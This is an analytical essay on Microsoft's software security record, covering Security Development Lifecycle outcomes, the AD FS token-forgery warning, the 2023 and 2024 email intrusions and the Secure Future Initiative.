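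SQL Server 2005 was one of the first products to go through the whole SDL from the beginning. It went nearly three years without a published vulnerability, as SQLServerCentral's *The First One* noted when that run ended. Litchfield's list has 58 vulnerabilities for the two older versions, SQL Server 7.0 and 2000, over the three years from late 2000. The Microsoft bulletin that ended the run covered four vulnerabilities and also applied to those older versions, so at least some of the flaws were probably in old code. Of all Microsoft's before-and-after counts, the SQL Server record is the hardest to explain only by changes in how hard people looked for vulnerabilities.

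Microsoft's web server, IIS, also improved sharply. Lipner and Howard reported only one security bulletin in two years for IIS 6, the version in Windows Server 2003. It concerned WebDAV, a component for editing files over the web, which Microsoft did not install by default. IIS was also off by default, but companies that used it for public websites had to turn it on, so attackers still had reason to look for vulnerabilities in it.

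### Windows Vista and the argument over Jones's counts

Jeff Jones, a strategist in Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, compared Windows Vista with Windows XP at the same age. According to IT Business, Vista had 36 fixed and 30 unfixed vulnerabilities at the end of its first year, while XP had 65 and 54. Computerworld's *Microsoft Vista most secure Windows* gives a total of 129 for XP, but the two counts add up to 119. Vista had about 45% fewer vulnerabilities, with or without the unfixed ones. Howard had said that Microsoft was aiming to reduce them by at least half, according to Softpedia, so Vista narrowly missed the target.

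Six months after release, Vista had 12 vulnerabilities to XP's 36, but its lead later shrank. Windows Server 2003's lead over Windows 2000 also shrank with time. Microsoft later reported 49 vulnerabilities for Server 2003 over two and a half years, compared with 84 for Windows 2000.

| Products compared | Time on sale | Older product | Newer product | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
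| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | 1 year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | 2.5 years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| Windows XP and Vista | 6 months | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| Windows XP and Vista | 1 year | 65 | 36 | 45% |

The counting rules differ somewhat between rows, which may exaggerate the trend. But Clark and colleagues' work on the honeymoon period suggests that researchers need time to learn a new product, which would shrink the lead over time. The early figures therefore probably overstate the lasting gain.

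Search effort could bias the Vista comparison in either direction. Softpedia pointed out in 2007 that Vista had only 6% of the operating-system market, which gave attackers little reason to study it. But the two versions shared code, so anyone searching XP for flaws was also searching part of Vista. XP's first year also included the 2002 halt, when thousands of Microsoft engineers searched for flaws in Windows.

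Much of the dispute over Jones's reports concerned his comparisons with other companies' products. He compared Vista with Mac OS X and several versions of Linux, and listed 360 fixed vulnerabilities for one Red Hat product in its first year. Critics objected that Linux comes with many optional programs. Jones answered on a Microsoft blog that in an earlier comparison he had left out Linux packages with no counterpart in Windows. Andrew Storms, research director at the security company nCircle, told Computerworld that there were still too many variables to compare Vista with Linux, though he accepted the comparison with XP. Pescatore, the Gartner analyst, agreed that Vista was a major improvement but thought it mattered more what attackers were targeting and how difficult it was to patch.

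### The same test on three versions of Office

Office 2003 shows how badly bulletin counts can mislead. It needed only two bulletins in its first two years. David LeBlanc of the Office team told Computerworld that attackers then changed tactics and people began to find problems in large numbers, in an article djtechnocrat (2007) reposted as *Microsoft Learns from the Fuzzing Lesson*. Office 2003 would have looked like a success after two years, even though the flaws were already in the code.

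In *Fuzzmarking* (2011), security researcher Dan Kaminsky describes how he, Adam Cecchetti and Mike Eddington fuzzed Office 2003, 2007 and 2010, feeding malformed documents to each version and recording the crashes. They did the same with the free rival OpenOffice and with several programs that read PDF files, and collected 175,334 crashes in all. Their method did not depend on how interested other people were in a product.

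Many crashes are harmless or repeat the same flaw, so the more useful figure is the number of distinct flaws that an attacker could exploit. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner reported 126 such flaws in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010, a fall of 94%. These totals include flaws that were only likely to be exploitable, according to Dark Reading's *Financial Services Industry Employs Microsoft SDL In New Secure Software Model*.

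This comparison has the strongest design of any here because it applies the same search effort to every version. If p, the chance of finding any given flaw, is also similar across versions, the ratio of flaws found is the ratio of flaws present. The result then doesn't depend on how many customers have a version, which products researchers find interesting that year, or how Microsoft groups flaws into bulletins. Linux Today's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice compared* reports that Will Dormann of CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, independently found a dramatic fall across versions of Office.

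The assumption about p is the weak point. By 2010 the SDL required half a million clean fuzzing runs before a product could ship, according to Microsoft's *Under The Kimono Of Office Security Engineering* (2010). So Microsoft had already removed many of the flaws that fuzzers find easily before outsiders tested the product with a fuzzer. Removing those flaws was worthwhile, since attackers use fuzzers too. But although the flaws that fuzzing finds fell by 94%, the rest may have fallen by much less.

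A reader named Gerard raised other objections in the comments on Kaminsky's post. He could not tell which versions of OpenOffice the researchers had used, and he asked how updates and file formats affected the results. These questions matter more for the comparison with OpenOffice than for the one between versions of Office.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the SDL. Crash rates fell sharply in the PDF programs too, which fits Kaminsky's original hypothesis that software under attack had generally improved. In 2010 another researcher, Charlie Miller, tested several companies' programs by changing one random bit of a PDF or PowerPoint file at a time. He found 20 exploitable bugs in Apple's Preview and three or four each in PowerPoint, Adobe Reader and OpenOffice, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Run its the fuzz* (2010). PowerPoint did much better than Preview, but no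 better than Adobe Reader and OpenOffice, which had never been through the SDL.

### Worms after the halt

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread to more computers than any earlier malicious program, Braverman reports in *Win32/Blaster*. It infected Windows 2000 and XP, which Microsoft had finished before the halt. But Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, so the thousands of people who spent two months reviewing Windows had missed it. Another worm, Sasser, followed in April 2004.

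The flaw behind the Conficker worm of 2008 lasted longer. *MS08-067* (Mador, Childs and Misner) explains that it let an attacker take full control of Windows XP or Windows Server 2003 over a network without logging in. The flaw had remained through the halt, the Final Security Review and more than five years on the market. Microsoft issued a patch in October 2008, two months before the Conficker.B version appeared, so delays in installing the patch were also partly responsible for the damage.

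Vista, a later product developed under the SDL, inherited a flaw from Windows 2000 in the code for animated mouse cursors. In Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*, Howard said that the company's static analysis tools treated the faulty construction as a very low-priority warning, and that extensive fuzzing had missed the flaw.

These failures are consistent with Lipner and Howard's 2005 statement that no review could find every flaw. A worm can spread through a single flaw, so its appearance is weak evidence about how many others the process removed. The worms do show that a product could pass every check and still contain a flaw serious enough to cause a worldwide outbreak.

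However, Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003. Microsoft had built that system with the compiler option /GS, which places a check value in memory next to data that attackers try to overwrite. If the value changes, the program stops. Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that the attack triggered this check and Windows shut the process down, which was inconvenient but much better than an infection.

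### The same kind of flaw, with fewer attacks

In February 2019 Matt Miller of the Microsoft Security Response Center presented twelve years of the company's vulnerability data. Each year, about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed and gave a CVE were memory-safety flaws. Microsoft (2019) acknowledged that the share had stayed near that level despite intense code review, training and static analysis, which are all parts of the SDL. In another post, Microsoft (2019) wrote that the problem was getting worse as its code base grew and it used more open-source software.

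The SDL could have reduced vulnerabilities without changing the share that were memory-safety flaws. If it had halved every kind of flaw, the share would still have been 70%. But Microsoft was fixing more vulnerabilities every year, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, so the number of memory-safety flaws must have risen too. More code and more searching could account for much of the rise.

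The share probably has more to do with programming languages than with anything particular to Microsoft. Gaynor (2021) lists 70% for the more serious flaws in Chrome, 72% for Firefox in 2019 and 71.5% for one version of Apple's macOS. Microsoft's training and tools had evidently not made its mix of flaws very different from that of other makers of C and C++ software.

The kinds of memory-safety flaw did change. In the mailing-list exchange *Microsoft SDL report card*, security curmudgeon (2011) argued that the number and types of Microsoft's flaws had hardly changed over the years. Christey (2011) replied that the numbers were unsurprising for such popular targets, but that the flaws were now mostly of obscure kinds, such as the use of memory that a program had already given back, rather than classic buffer overruns. He took this as a sign of noticeable improvement. His reply is reasonable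 evidence that Microsoft had removed many of the easier flaws, though he relied on his general knowledge of the reports and gave no counts.

Meanwhile, attackers were exploiting fewer of the flaws. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* covers vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code remotely, and sorts the exploited ones by when the first known attack happened.

| First known attack | 2010 | 2013 |
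|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

Microsoft credited exploit defenses and faster updating. The main defenses were Data Execution Prevention (DEP), which stops a program from running code that an attacker has placed among its data, and address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory.

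The number of exploited vulnerabilities fell by 50, and vulnerabilities that attackers first used after a patch was out account for 46 of that drop. This suggests that faster updating was the cause, since a flaw is less useful to an attacker when most computers will have the patch within a month. But exploit defenses could produce the same pattern if they discouraged ordinary criminals and had less effect on the well-funded groups that use zero-days. Microsoft's comparison also starts from the worst year in its data, which makes the drop look as large as possible.

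PortSwigger reports that the number of exploited flaws fell steadily after 2010 even as Microsoft fixed more flaws, so the share exploited fell even faster. Matt Miller said in MacSurfer's *Microsoft* that by 2019 attacks were uncommon within 30 days of a patch unless attackers had already been using the flaw.

### What each kind of work probably contributed

Careful coding and testing probably explain most of the SQL Server record and the Office fuzzing results. In both cases people searched for flaws and found few, and an exploit defense would not have hidden flaws from them. In a smaller example, a researcher at a March 2011 hacking contest used three vulnerabilities to break into Internet Explorer 8. Microsoft had already eliminated two of them from the next version (Schwartz, 2011, *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks*), but people still using version 8 had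 all three.

Repairs to old code may have mattered more than better habits in new code. Howard wrote in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* that a file's age was the best single indicator of how many vulnerabilities it was likely to contain, ahead of its length, complexity or how often people had changed it. That agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that most of the gain in OpenBSD and Firefox came from existing code. If repairs did matter more, the security push, which sends engineers back through old code, would be one of the more valuable parts of the SDL. However, people have had longer to find flaws in old code, which may explain some of the link between age and vulnerabilities.

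Turning features off protected customers from flaws that nobody had found yet. In 2004 Microsoft turned on Windows XP's firewall by default, and PortSwigger lists this among the changes that ended the regular worm outbreaks. A worm has to reach a machine over the network before it can use a flaw, so the firewall was probably one of the most effective changes of the period. It would barely affect a count of CVEs, because a firewall blocks access to flaws without removing them.

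Running programs with fewer privileges helped in a similar way. In a post on Microsoft's Vista Security blog, quoted by Computerworld, Microsoft director Austin Wilson wrote that 12 of the 23 bulletins that affected Vista through January 2008 mentioned a lower impact for people without administrator rights.

The fall in exploited flaws after 2010 came more from exploit defenses and faster updating than from careful coding. Microsoft made the SDL mandatory in 2004, but the number of exploited flaws did not peak until 2010, and the total number of flaws kept rising. According to MSPoweruser's *Study*, Matt Miller found that two-thirds of zero-days from 2015 to 2019 did not work against recent versions of Windows. This somewhat exaggerates the benefit of running a recent version, because attackers write exploits for the versions their targets use.

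The defenses could do less when other companies' programs didn't fully use them. Microsoft's *SDL Progress Report*, published in March 2011, covers 2004 to 2010 (Microsoft 2011). Schwartz writes that Microsoft examined 41 popular programs for the report, including some of its own, and found that 71% fully used DEP but only 34% fully used ASLR. These figures measure how widely programs used the defenses, not how many attacks the defenses stopped.

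In 2012 Lipner told Dark Reading that, over 18 months, the newest versions of Microsoft's products had 30% fewer exploitable vulnerabilities than its supported products as a whole. The figure combines the effects of careful coding and exploit defenses, so it doesn't show which did more. By 2019 Matt Miller had concluded that defenses alone would not be enough, and he wanted to move developers to safer languages such as Rust and C#.

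### Estimates of savings

Lipner and Howard wrote that the benefits of more secure software, including fewer patches, outweighed the costs, but they gave no figure for either. mintywhite's *Vista vulnerability report published for year 1* gives the most specific estimate for Vista, a saving of £480,000 a year. The estimate assumes that each round of patching cost £30,000, as one customer had said, and compares the nine days on which Microsoft released patches in Vista's first year with the 25 in XP's.

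Most of that saving came from the monthly release schedule. In XP's first year the schedule did not yet exist, so Microsoft released the 30 bulletins as they were ready. On a monthly schedule they would have needed about 12 days at most, so the schedule accounts for at least 13 of the 16 days saved. On those figures, having fewer flaws saved the customer no more than about £90,000.

David Ladd, who managed Microsoft's SDL group, told Schwartz that a secure-development program would more than pay for itself if it prevented two security problems a year. He compared the $400,000 a year needed to run a program with an average cost of $300,000 to deal with one problem, a figure from a 2010 report by the research firm Aberdeen Group. His argument works for a company that writes software for its own use and suffers the break-ins itself. When Microsoft sold flawed software, its customers bore most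 of the cost of patching and break-ins, so the SDL could pay for itself only if customers considered security when deciding what to buy.

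## How security lost priority at Microsoft during the cloud race

In September 2014 Microsoft closed the Trustworthy Computing group as a separate organization and moved its remaining security staff into the cloud division. Over the next nine years, attackers twice read the email of senior US officials by forging login tokens, the digital passes that identify a user to a service. Both times Microsoft had put off work that would have made the attack harder.

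### The end of the Trustworthy Computing group

Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group as part of the largest layoffs in the company's history. It was cutting about 18,000 jobs, including about 2,100 in the September round, according to Paoli's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs*. Microsoft did not disclose how many of those were in Trustworthy Computing. The group's privacy staff moved to the legal department, according to Lemos's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (2014).

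Scott Charney, who led the group, denied that Microsoft was losing interest in security. He wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward*, "I was the architect of these changes". He would continue to lead the security team from inside the cloud division. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and Operational Security Assurance, a companion program for running online services, would still apply to the whole company. Charney argued that Microsoft had designed its security processes for boxed products that shipped every three years. Engineers change a cloud service all the time, so he wanted security staff working next to them.

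Christopher Budd, who had left Microsoft's response center for the security company Trend Micro, also thought the move could help. He told Lemos that most of Microsoft's security improvements came before it set up Trustworthy Computing as a separate group in 2008. Paoli quotes him as saying that the group lacked power because it earned no revenue, and that security staff had got more done when they were part of Windows.

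The SDL relied on people outside a product group to make the final check before release, but under the new arrangement the central security team belonged to the division that sold Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The response center, which decides which reported flaws Microsoft will fix, also came under an Azure vice president, though one responsible for security. This was not entirely new, since the center had belonged to Windows Server marketing in 2001.

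### What Microsoft rewarded

Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014 and staked the company's future on Azure, which was far behind Amazon's cloud service. In June 2024 the news organization ProPublica published interviews with former employees, who said product managers' pay had depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who joined Microsoft's security response center in 2016, called Azure "the Wild West" and said people there won promotions for new features, not for fixing security bugs.

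The response center received hundreds or thousands of reports a month and had too few people to handle them. Dustin Childs, another former member, said this trained the staff to look for reasons not to fix a flaw. They often left a repair to the next version of the product, which could be years away. They also rejected reports because the flaw did not cross a "security boundary". The center had not formally defined that term, and by 2017 outside researchers were printing it on joke T-shirts.

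Nick DiCola, a former manager, said Microsoft's product teams felt they had to win new markets whatever the consequences, because customers tend to stay with the product they buy first. In 2002 Microsoft could stop work on Windows for two months and expect its customers to wait, but in the cloud business it was the challenger, and a customer who chose Amazon during a delay might never switch to Microsoft.

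These accounts come from former Microsoft employees, some of whom now work for other security companies. The accounts do not establish whether the center declined a larger share of reports than it had ten years earlier. The cloud race also did not create the problem, since product groups were already making excuses for not fixing flaws in 2001. But the former employees broadly agree with one another, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

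### The warning about AD FS

Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) is a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once and then use many programs, including cloud services from Microsoft and other companies. Customers run it on their own servers. When an employee opens a cloud service, the service sends the employee's browser to AD FS, which checks the employee's identity and returns a token containing their name and permissions, signed with a private key. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the employee in.

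Anyone who copies the private key can therefore write tokens that the cloud service will accept. In *Golden SAML*, Reiner (2017) described this attack for the security company CyberArk and named it after SAML, the standard for these tokens. The attacker breaks into the customer's network and takes over the account that runs AD FS. With the key from that account, the attacker can pose as any user, with any permissions, from almost any computer. Changing the user's password does not stop the attacker, and neither does a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, because AD FS is no longer involved in the login.

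Andrew Harris, who investigated break-ins at Microsoft's most sensitive customers, told ProPublica that he had found this weakness earlier, after months of research that began with a 2016 attack on a large technology company. He reported it to the response center, which declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first need access to the customer's own server, which they regarded as the security boundary. Harris objected that Microsoft was selling the cloud as the safest place for data, even though an AD FS customer's cloud data was only as safe as that customer's own servers.

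Harris then went to the managers of Microsoft's login products. He said they agreed the problem was serious but did not agree that they should fix it quickly. He knew a permanent fix would take time, so he proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, the feature that carried a login over to the cloud. The customers' employees would then have to log in a second time.

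According to Harris, product manager Mark Morowczynski objected that a public warning would alert attackers. He also said the change would cause trouble for federal employees, who had to log in with smart cards that would not work for the second login. Microsoft wanted a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract that the government was about to announce. It would also have lost an advantage over Okta, a rival login company whose users already had to sign in twice. Harris recalled Morowczynski telling him that the refusal was a business decision, not a technical one.

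CyberArk published Reiner's description and a tool for carrying out the attack in November 2017. Harris raised the problem again with the response center, the product group and two executives, without success. In 2019 researchers from the security company Mandiant demonstrated the attack at a conference and released more tools. Meanwhile Harris was warning customers he knew personally, and the New York Police Department agreed to turn the feature off.

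Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later the public learned that Russian government hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. The hackers then forged AD FS tokens at some of the victims. They took data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons, and got into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering a long-term replacement in 2022.

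### Whether AD FS had a vulnerability

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. When ProPublica asked in 2024 about Harris's warnings, a spokesperson said that Microsoft had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus.

Many specialists took that view. Reiner wrote that the attack did not rely on a vulnerability in AD FS, and compared it to an older attack that vendors do not fix because the attacker must already control the victim's network. CyberArk's Lavi Lazarovitz said that other researchers were dismissive when his team described the attack in a private chat group. *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), which the US National Security Agency wrote during the SolarWinds response, states that such techniques "alone do not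 constitute vulnerabilities" in SAML or the login services. It also describes attackers forging tokens through products from another company, VMware.

The response center's classification was therefore reasonable. Any system that trusts a signature will fail when someone steals the signing key, and an ordinary patch could not have changed that. The attack still works. *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, July 2026) calls it one of the most effective ways to forge identities in Microsoft's systems and describes how Mandiant's testers recovered a working AD FS key. Mathew recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that does not release it.

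Whatever the weakness was called, Microsoft still had to decide whether to warn its customers. Secrecy made some sense in 2016, when few people knew of the attack. After November 2017, attackers could read the instructions and download a tool, while many customers still did not know they were exposed. Microsoft could recommend Harris's interim fix when it had to, as it did in December 2020.

An earlier warning would have prevented only part of the damage. Smith told Congress that the attackers had forged AD FS tokens in 15%, or nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. They had other methods too. According to a fuller version of the NSA advisory, quoted in Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, attackers who could not steal the key would try to make the cloud service trust their own certificate.

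The evidence about Microsoft's motives is weaker than the evidence about its actions, because it rests mainly on Harris's memory of conversations with Morowczynski, who did not return ProPublica's calls. Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time, so he probably did not invent the story later, but they knew the managers' reasons only from him. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that examines major cyberattacks, might have settled the question, but it never investigated SolarWinds, as Schneier (2024) discusses in *On the CSRB's Non-Investigation of the SolarWinds Attack*.

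### The theft of officials' email in 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board did investigate the next large case, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account. In May and June 2023, a group connected to the Chinese government read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

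The attackers again forged tokens with a stolen signing key, but this time the key was Microsoft's, so customers could not have protected themselves by securing their servers. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes.

Companies that run login systems normally rotate their signing keys, replacing them at intervals so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts but still rotated its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after linking a major cloud outage to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. The 2016 key, due for retirement that March, stayed valid, and Microsoft had no automatic alert for the key's age.

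Pausing a procedure for a few weeks after it causes an outage is sensible, but Microsoft let the pause run for two years without finishing the automatic replacement it already used elsewhere. This could happen without anyone deciding that security mattered less than features, because other work kept taking priority over the replacement.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a consumer key could open government mailboxes when it should not have. In 2018 Microsoft began to publish the keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. Programs that used them then had to check both that a signature was valid and that the right kind of key had made it. Microsoft's documentation explained the second check, but its standard code library performed only the first. When the mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its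 developers assumed that the library did both, so a token signed with a consumer key could open business email.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium license that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. When the alert went off in mid-June, the department contacted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought that license. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging for them but could not supply records from before then. Tests by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, suggested that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Lawfare also attributes the discovery to the combination of paid logs and custom rules. Even with the log, smaller organizations would struggle to analyze so much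 data.

Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It assigned teams to investigate 46 possible explanations. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. It corrected the public statement in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it several times.

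### A second break-in within months

While the Board was still working, Russian government hackers got into Microsoft's email. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the attack began in late November 2023, the same month the company announced its second security program. The hackers tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying, and guessed the password of an old test account. They used that account's permissions to read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

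The legacy account that the hackers broke into had no second login check, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT had no MFA*. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and at first said it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code. It later confirmed that they had accessed source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

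Microsoft stated that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services. That was probably true, but it means that a company selling security to others had left an old account open to one of the simplest attacks. Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems immediately, even if this disrupted its business, so it already had suitable standards but had not applied them everywhere.

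### The Review Board's case against Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It gave seven grounds:

1. A series of avoidable errors by Microsoft allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. Microsoft did not notice the theft of its own signing key and relied on a customer to report the intrusion.
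3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 Microsoft let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its network without noticing that attackers had already compromised it.
5. Microsoft left its mistaken explanation of the key theft uncorrected for months.
6. The separate attack disclosed in January 2024 reached executives' email, source code and internal systems.
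7. Microsoft's products are so important to national security, the economy and public health that the company must meet the highest standards.

The last of these sets a standard and is not evidence that Microsoft had a poor culture. The laptop is also weaker evidence than it looks. The same Chinese group used it to enter Microsoft's network, and Microsoft believes this led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence that it did. The Board did not investigate the January 2024 attack.

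The comparison with other providers matters more because it answers the objection that no company can keep out a determined government. Google had redesigned its login system to record most tokens as it issued them, so that it could reject forged ones. It also rotated keys automatically wherever possible. Amazon's cloud service signs each request with a signature that authorizes only that action, and Oracle's requires each customer to have its own keys. With either design, one stolen key could not have opened mailboxes around the world. Microsoft had a single key for all consumer accounts, and the error in its mail system made that key work for business accounts too.

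The Board learned about these controls largely from briefings by companies that compete with Microsoft, and it did not test how well the controls worked. Still, the basic designs are not secret, and the Board judged that each recommended control would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack. In *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for every issue in the Board's report and agreed that stronger steps would have prevented both the Chinese and the Russian attack.

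The Board quoted Gates's 2002 instruction to choose security over features and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It urged the company to consider holding back new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements, much as it had done with Windows. "Drifted" describes the decision to stop rotating keys in 2021 better than it describes the consumer login system as a whole. Microsoft designed that system more than twenty years before the report and had never automated its key rotation, so it had apparently never fully applied Gates's rule there, even though his memo explicitly covered web services.

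Microsoft lost little business over these failures. At a House hearing in June 2024, Representative Bennie Thompson said the company supplied an estimated 85% of the federal government's productivity software, and that a reported 25 to 30% of its government revenue came from contracts awarded without competition (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). After SolarWinds, Microsoft still won part of the Pentagon contract, and its share price had roughly doubled by mid-2024, largely because of Azure and AI. Federal agencies that already ran on Microsoft software could not switch as easily as companies unhappy with its web server could in 2001, so Microsoft had less commercial reason to put security first.

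### Whether the SDL was aimed at a different problem

The SDL may have failed, or the attackers may have used weaknesses it was never meant to find. The table compares those weaknesses with the SDL's steps as Lipner and Howard described them.

| Weakness | Where it lay | SDL step that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could copy the AD FS signing key | Design of a product that customers run | Threat modeling, or the response phase after Harris's report |
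| The mail system accepted consumer keys for business accounts | Design and code of Microsoft's own service | Threat modeling, code review or testing |
| A signing key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Running of Microsoft's own service | None |
| A compromised laptop joined the network after an acquisition | Microsoft's internal network | None |
| An old test account had no second login check | Microsoft's internal network | None |

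Three of the five weaknesses were outside the SDL's main purpose, which was to reduce flaws in code before Microsoft shipped it. Reviewing a login system's code does not reveal, for example, that nobody has changed its keys for years. With boxed software, customers managed the keys and accounts themselves. Once Microsoft ran the service, every customer's security depended partly on how well Microsoft managed its own keys and accounts.

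The error in the mail system was an ordinary SDL failure. A threat model for a mail service should cover what happens if someone presents a token signed with the wrong key, and a simple test would have shown that the service accepted it. This was a basic mistake in one of the most sensitive parts of the system. The code dated from 2022, so it was not old code that Microsoft had inherited.

In the AD FS case, by contrast, Microsoft's process worked up to a point. An employee found and reported the weakness, and the responsible managers understood it. The SDL's response phase could alert them to a problem but could not make them accept a second login screen or risk losing a contract. The Final Security Review gave the central team some power over products that had not yet shipped, but AD FS was already in use, so there was no release to hold back. Cloud services have a similar problem, because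 their engineers release changes continually and outsiders have no single date on which to stop them.

The Board's explanation, that managers gave security too little weight when setting priorities, also accounts for the rest of the failures more convincingly than a missing program or a lack of suitable rules. Operational Security Assurance existed by 2014, and Charney wrote that year that processes designed for boxed products were not sufficient for the cloud. Microsoft knew how to do the work, since it had automated key rotation in one login system but left the other on a manual process.

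The 2014 reorganization is harder to blame, because the manual key system was much older and Microsoft did not stop rotating the keys until 2021. Security also did not get worse everywhere, since attackers exploited fewer flaws in Microsoft's shipped software throughout the 2010s, even as the company fell behind its rivals in protecting its cloud logins.

Vulnerability counts would not have revealed that difference. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that cloud providers do not always register a CVE for flaws they can fix without customer action, and it asked them to start doing so, including for flaws like the one in Microsoft's mail system. Even if they did, an unrotated key or a forgotten test account would not get a CVE.

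## Microsoft's second company-wide program, from 2023

In November 2023 Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), its second company-wide security program. The SFI has taken at least 22 times as much engineering work as the 2002 halt in Windows development, but this time Microsoft kept adding features to its products. The company's figures show that it did much of the work it promised. It is less clear whether its customers suffered fewer attacks as a result. In 2026 AI tools also began to find vulnerabilities so quickly that the usual counts of them became a poor measure of the program's effect.

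### From the launch to the six pillars

Brad Smith announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) less than five months after the State Department noticed intruders in its Microsoft email. In Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023), he said the program was needed because attackers were becoming faster and more sophisticated, and mentioned the attacks on Microsoft's own cloud only in passing. He compared the program to Trustworthy Computing and promised work on AI-based defenses, software engineering and international rules against attacks on civilians.

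Charlie Bell, the head of security, and two other executives set out the engineering plans in an email to staff, which Microsoft (2023) published the same day. They wanted a "dynamic" version of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), in which security checks run continuously as engineers change a service. Microsoft would run an automated code-analysis tool on all its commercial products and make more use of memory-safe languages. It would also keep its signing keys in hardware security modules and replace them automatically, a promise that dealt directly with the cause of the 2023 break-in. Finally, it would halve the time it took to fix cloud vulnerabilities.

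Risky Business' *Microsoft should look to the past* objected that, unlike Gates's memo, the launch messages named no changed priorities and nothing Microsoft would give up. The criticism was fair, since Bell and his colleagues told engineers that the changes would speed up innovation rather than preparing them for delays.

Microsoft went further in May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board called its security culture inadequate. Satya Nadella told employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, such as releasing new features or supporting old systems. Microsoft also reorganized the engineering work into six pillars, with 28 objectives in total. Most of the examples in the table come from Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*.

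| Pillar | Example of the work |
|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | Moving signing keys into hardware that does not release them |
| Tenants and production systems | Deleting unused tenants, the separate environments in which customers or test teams work |
| Networks | Listing every network device and dividing the network into isolated parts |
| Engineering systems | Checking that a real person is present before production code changes |
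| Monitoring and detection | Keeping security logs for at least two years |
| Response and remediation | Fixing cloud vulnerabilities faster |

Most of these pillars concern how Microsoft runs its own systems, which was the main gap in the SDL.

Microsoft also changed how it managed and rewarded people. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, senior leaders began reviewing the program weekly and updating the board quarterly. Each engineering division got a deputy chief information security officer. Every employee now has a security goal that counts in their performance review, a direct response to the complaint that people at Azure won promotions only for new features. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight managers give this goal.

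Smith told Congress in June 2024 that security would also determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' annual bonuses. These executives receive most of their pay in stock, so even a very bad year for security would cost them only a small part of their income.

### What the program cost

By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). That is about 31,000 engineer-years, compared with about 1,400 for the 2002 halt. If an engineer costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year, the work cost $6 billion to $9 billion. Spread over the program's roughly 17 months, it averages about 22,000 full-time engineers.

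Microsoft reported this total itself and did not explain how it was counted. The total probably includes work the company would have done anyway, such as replacing old systems. Microsoft is also several times larger than it was in 2002, so the effort grew less than 22-fold relative to the company's size. Even after allowing generously for both, this was far more work than the 2002 halt.

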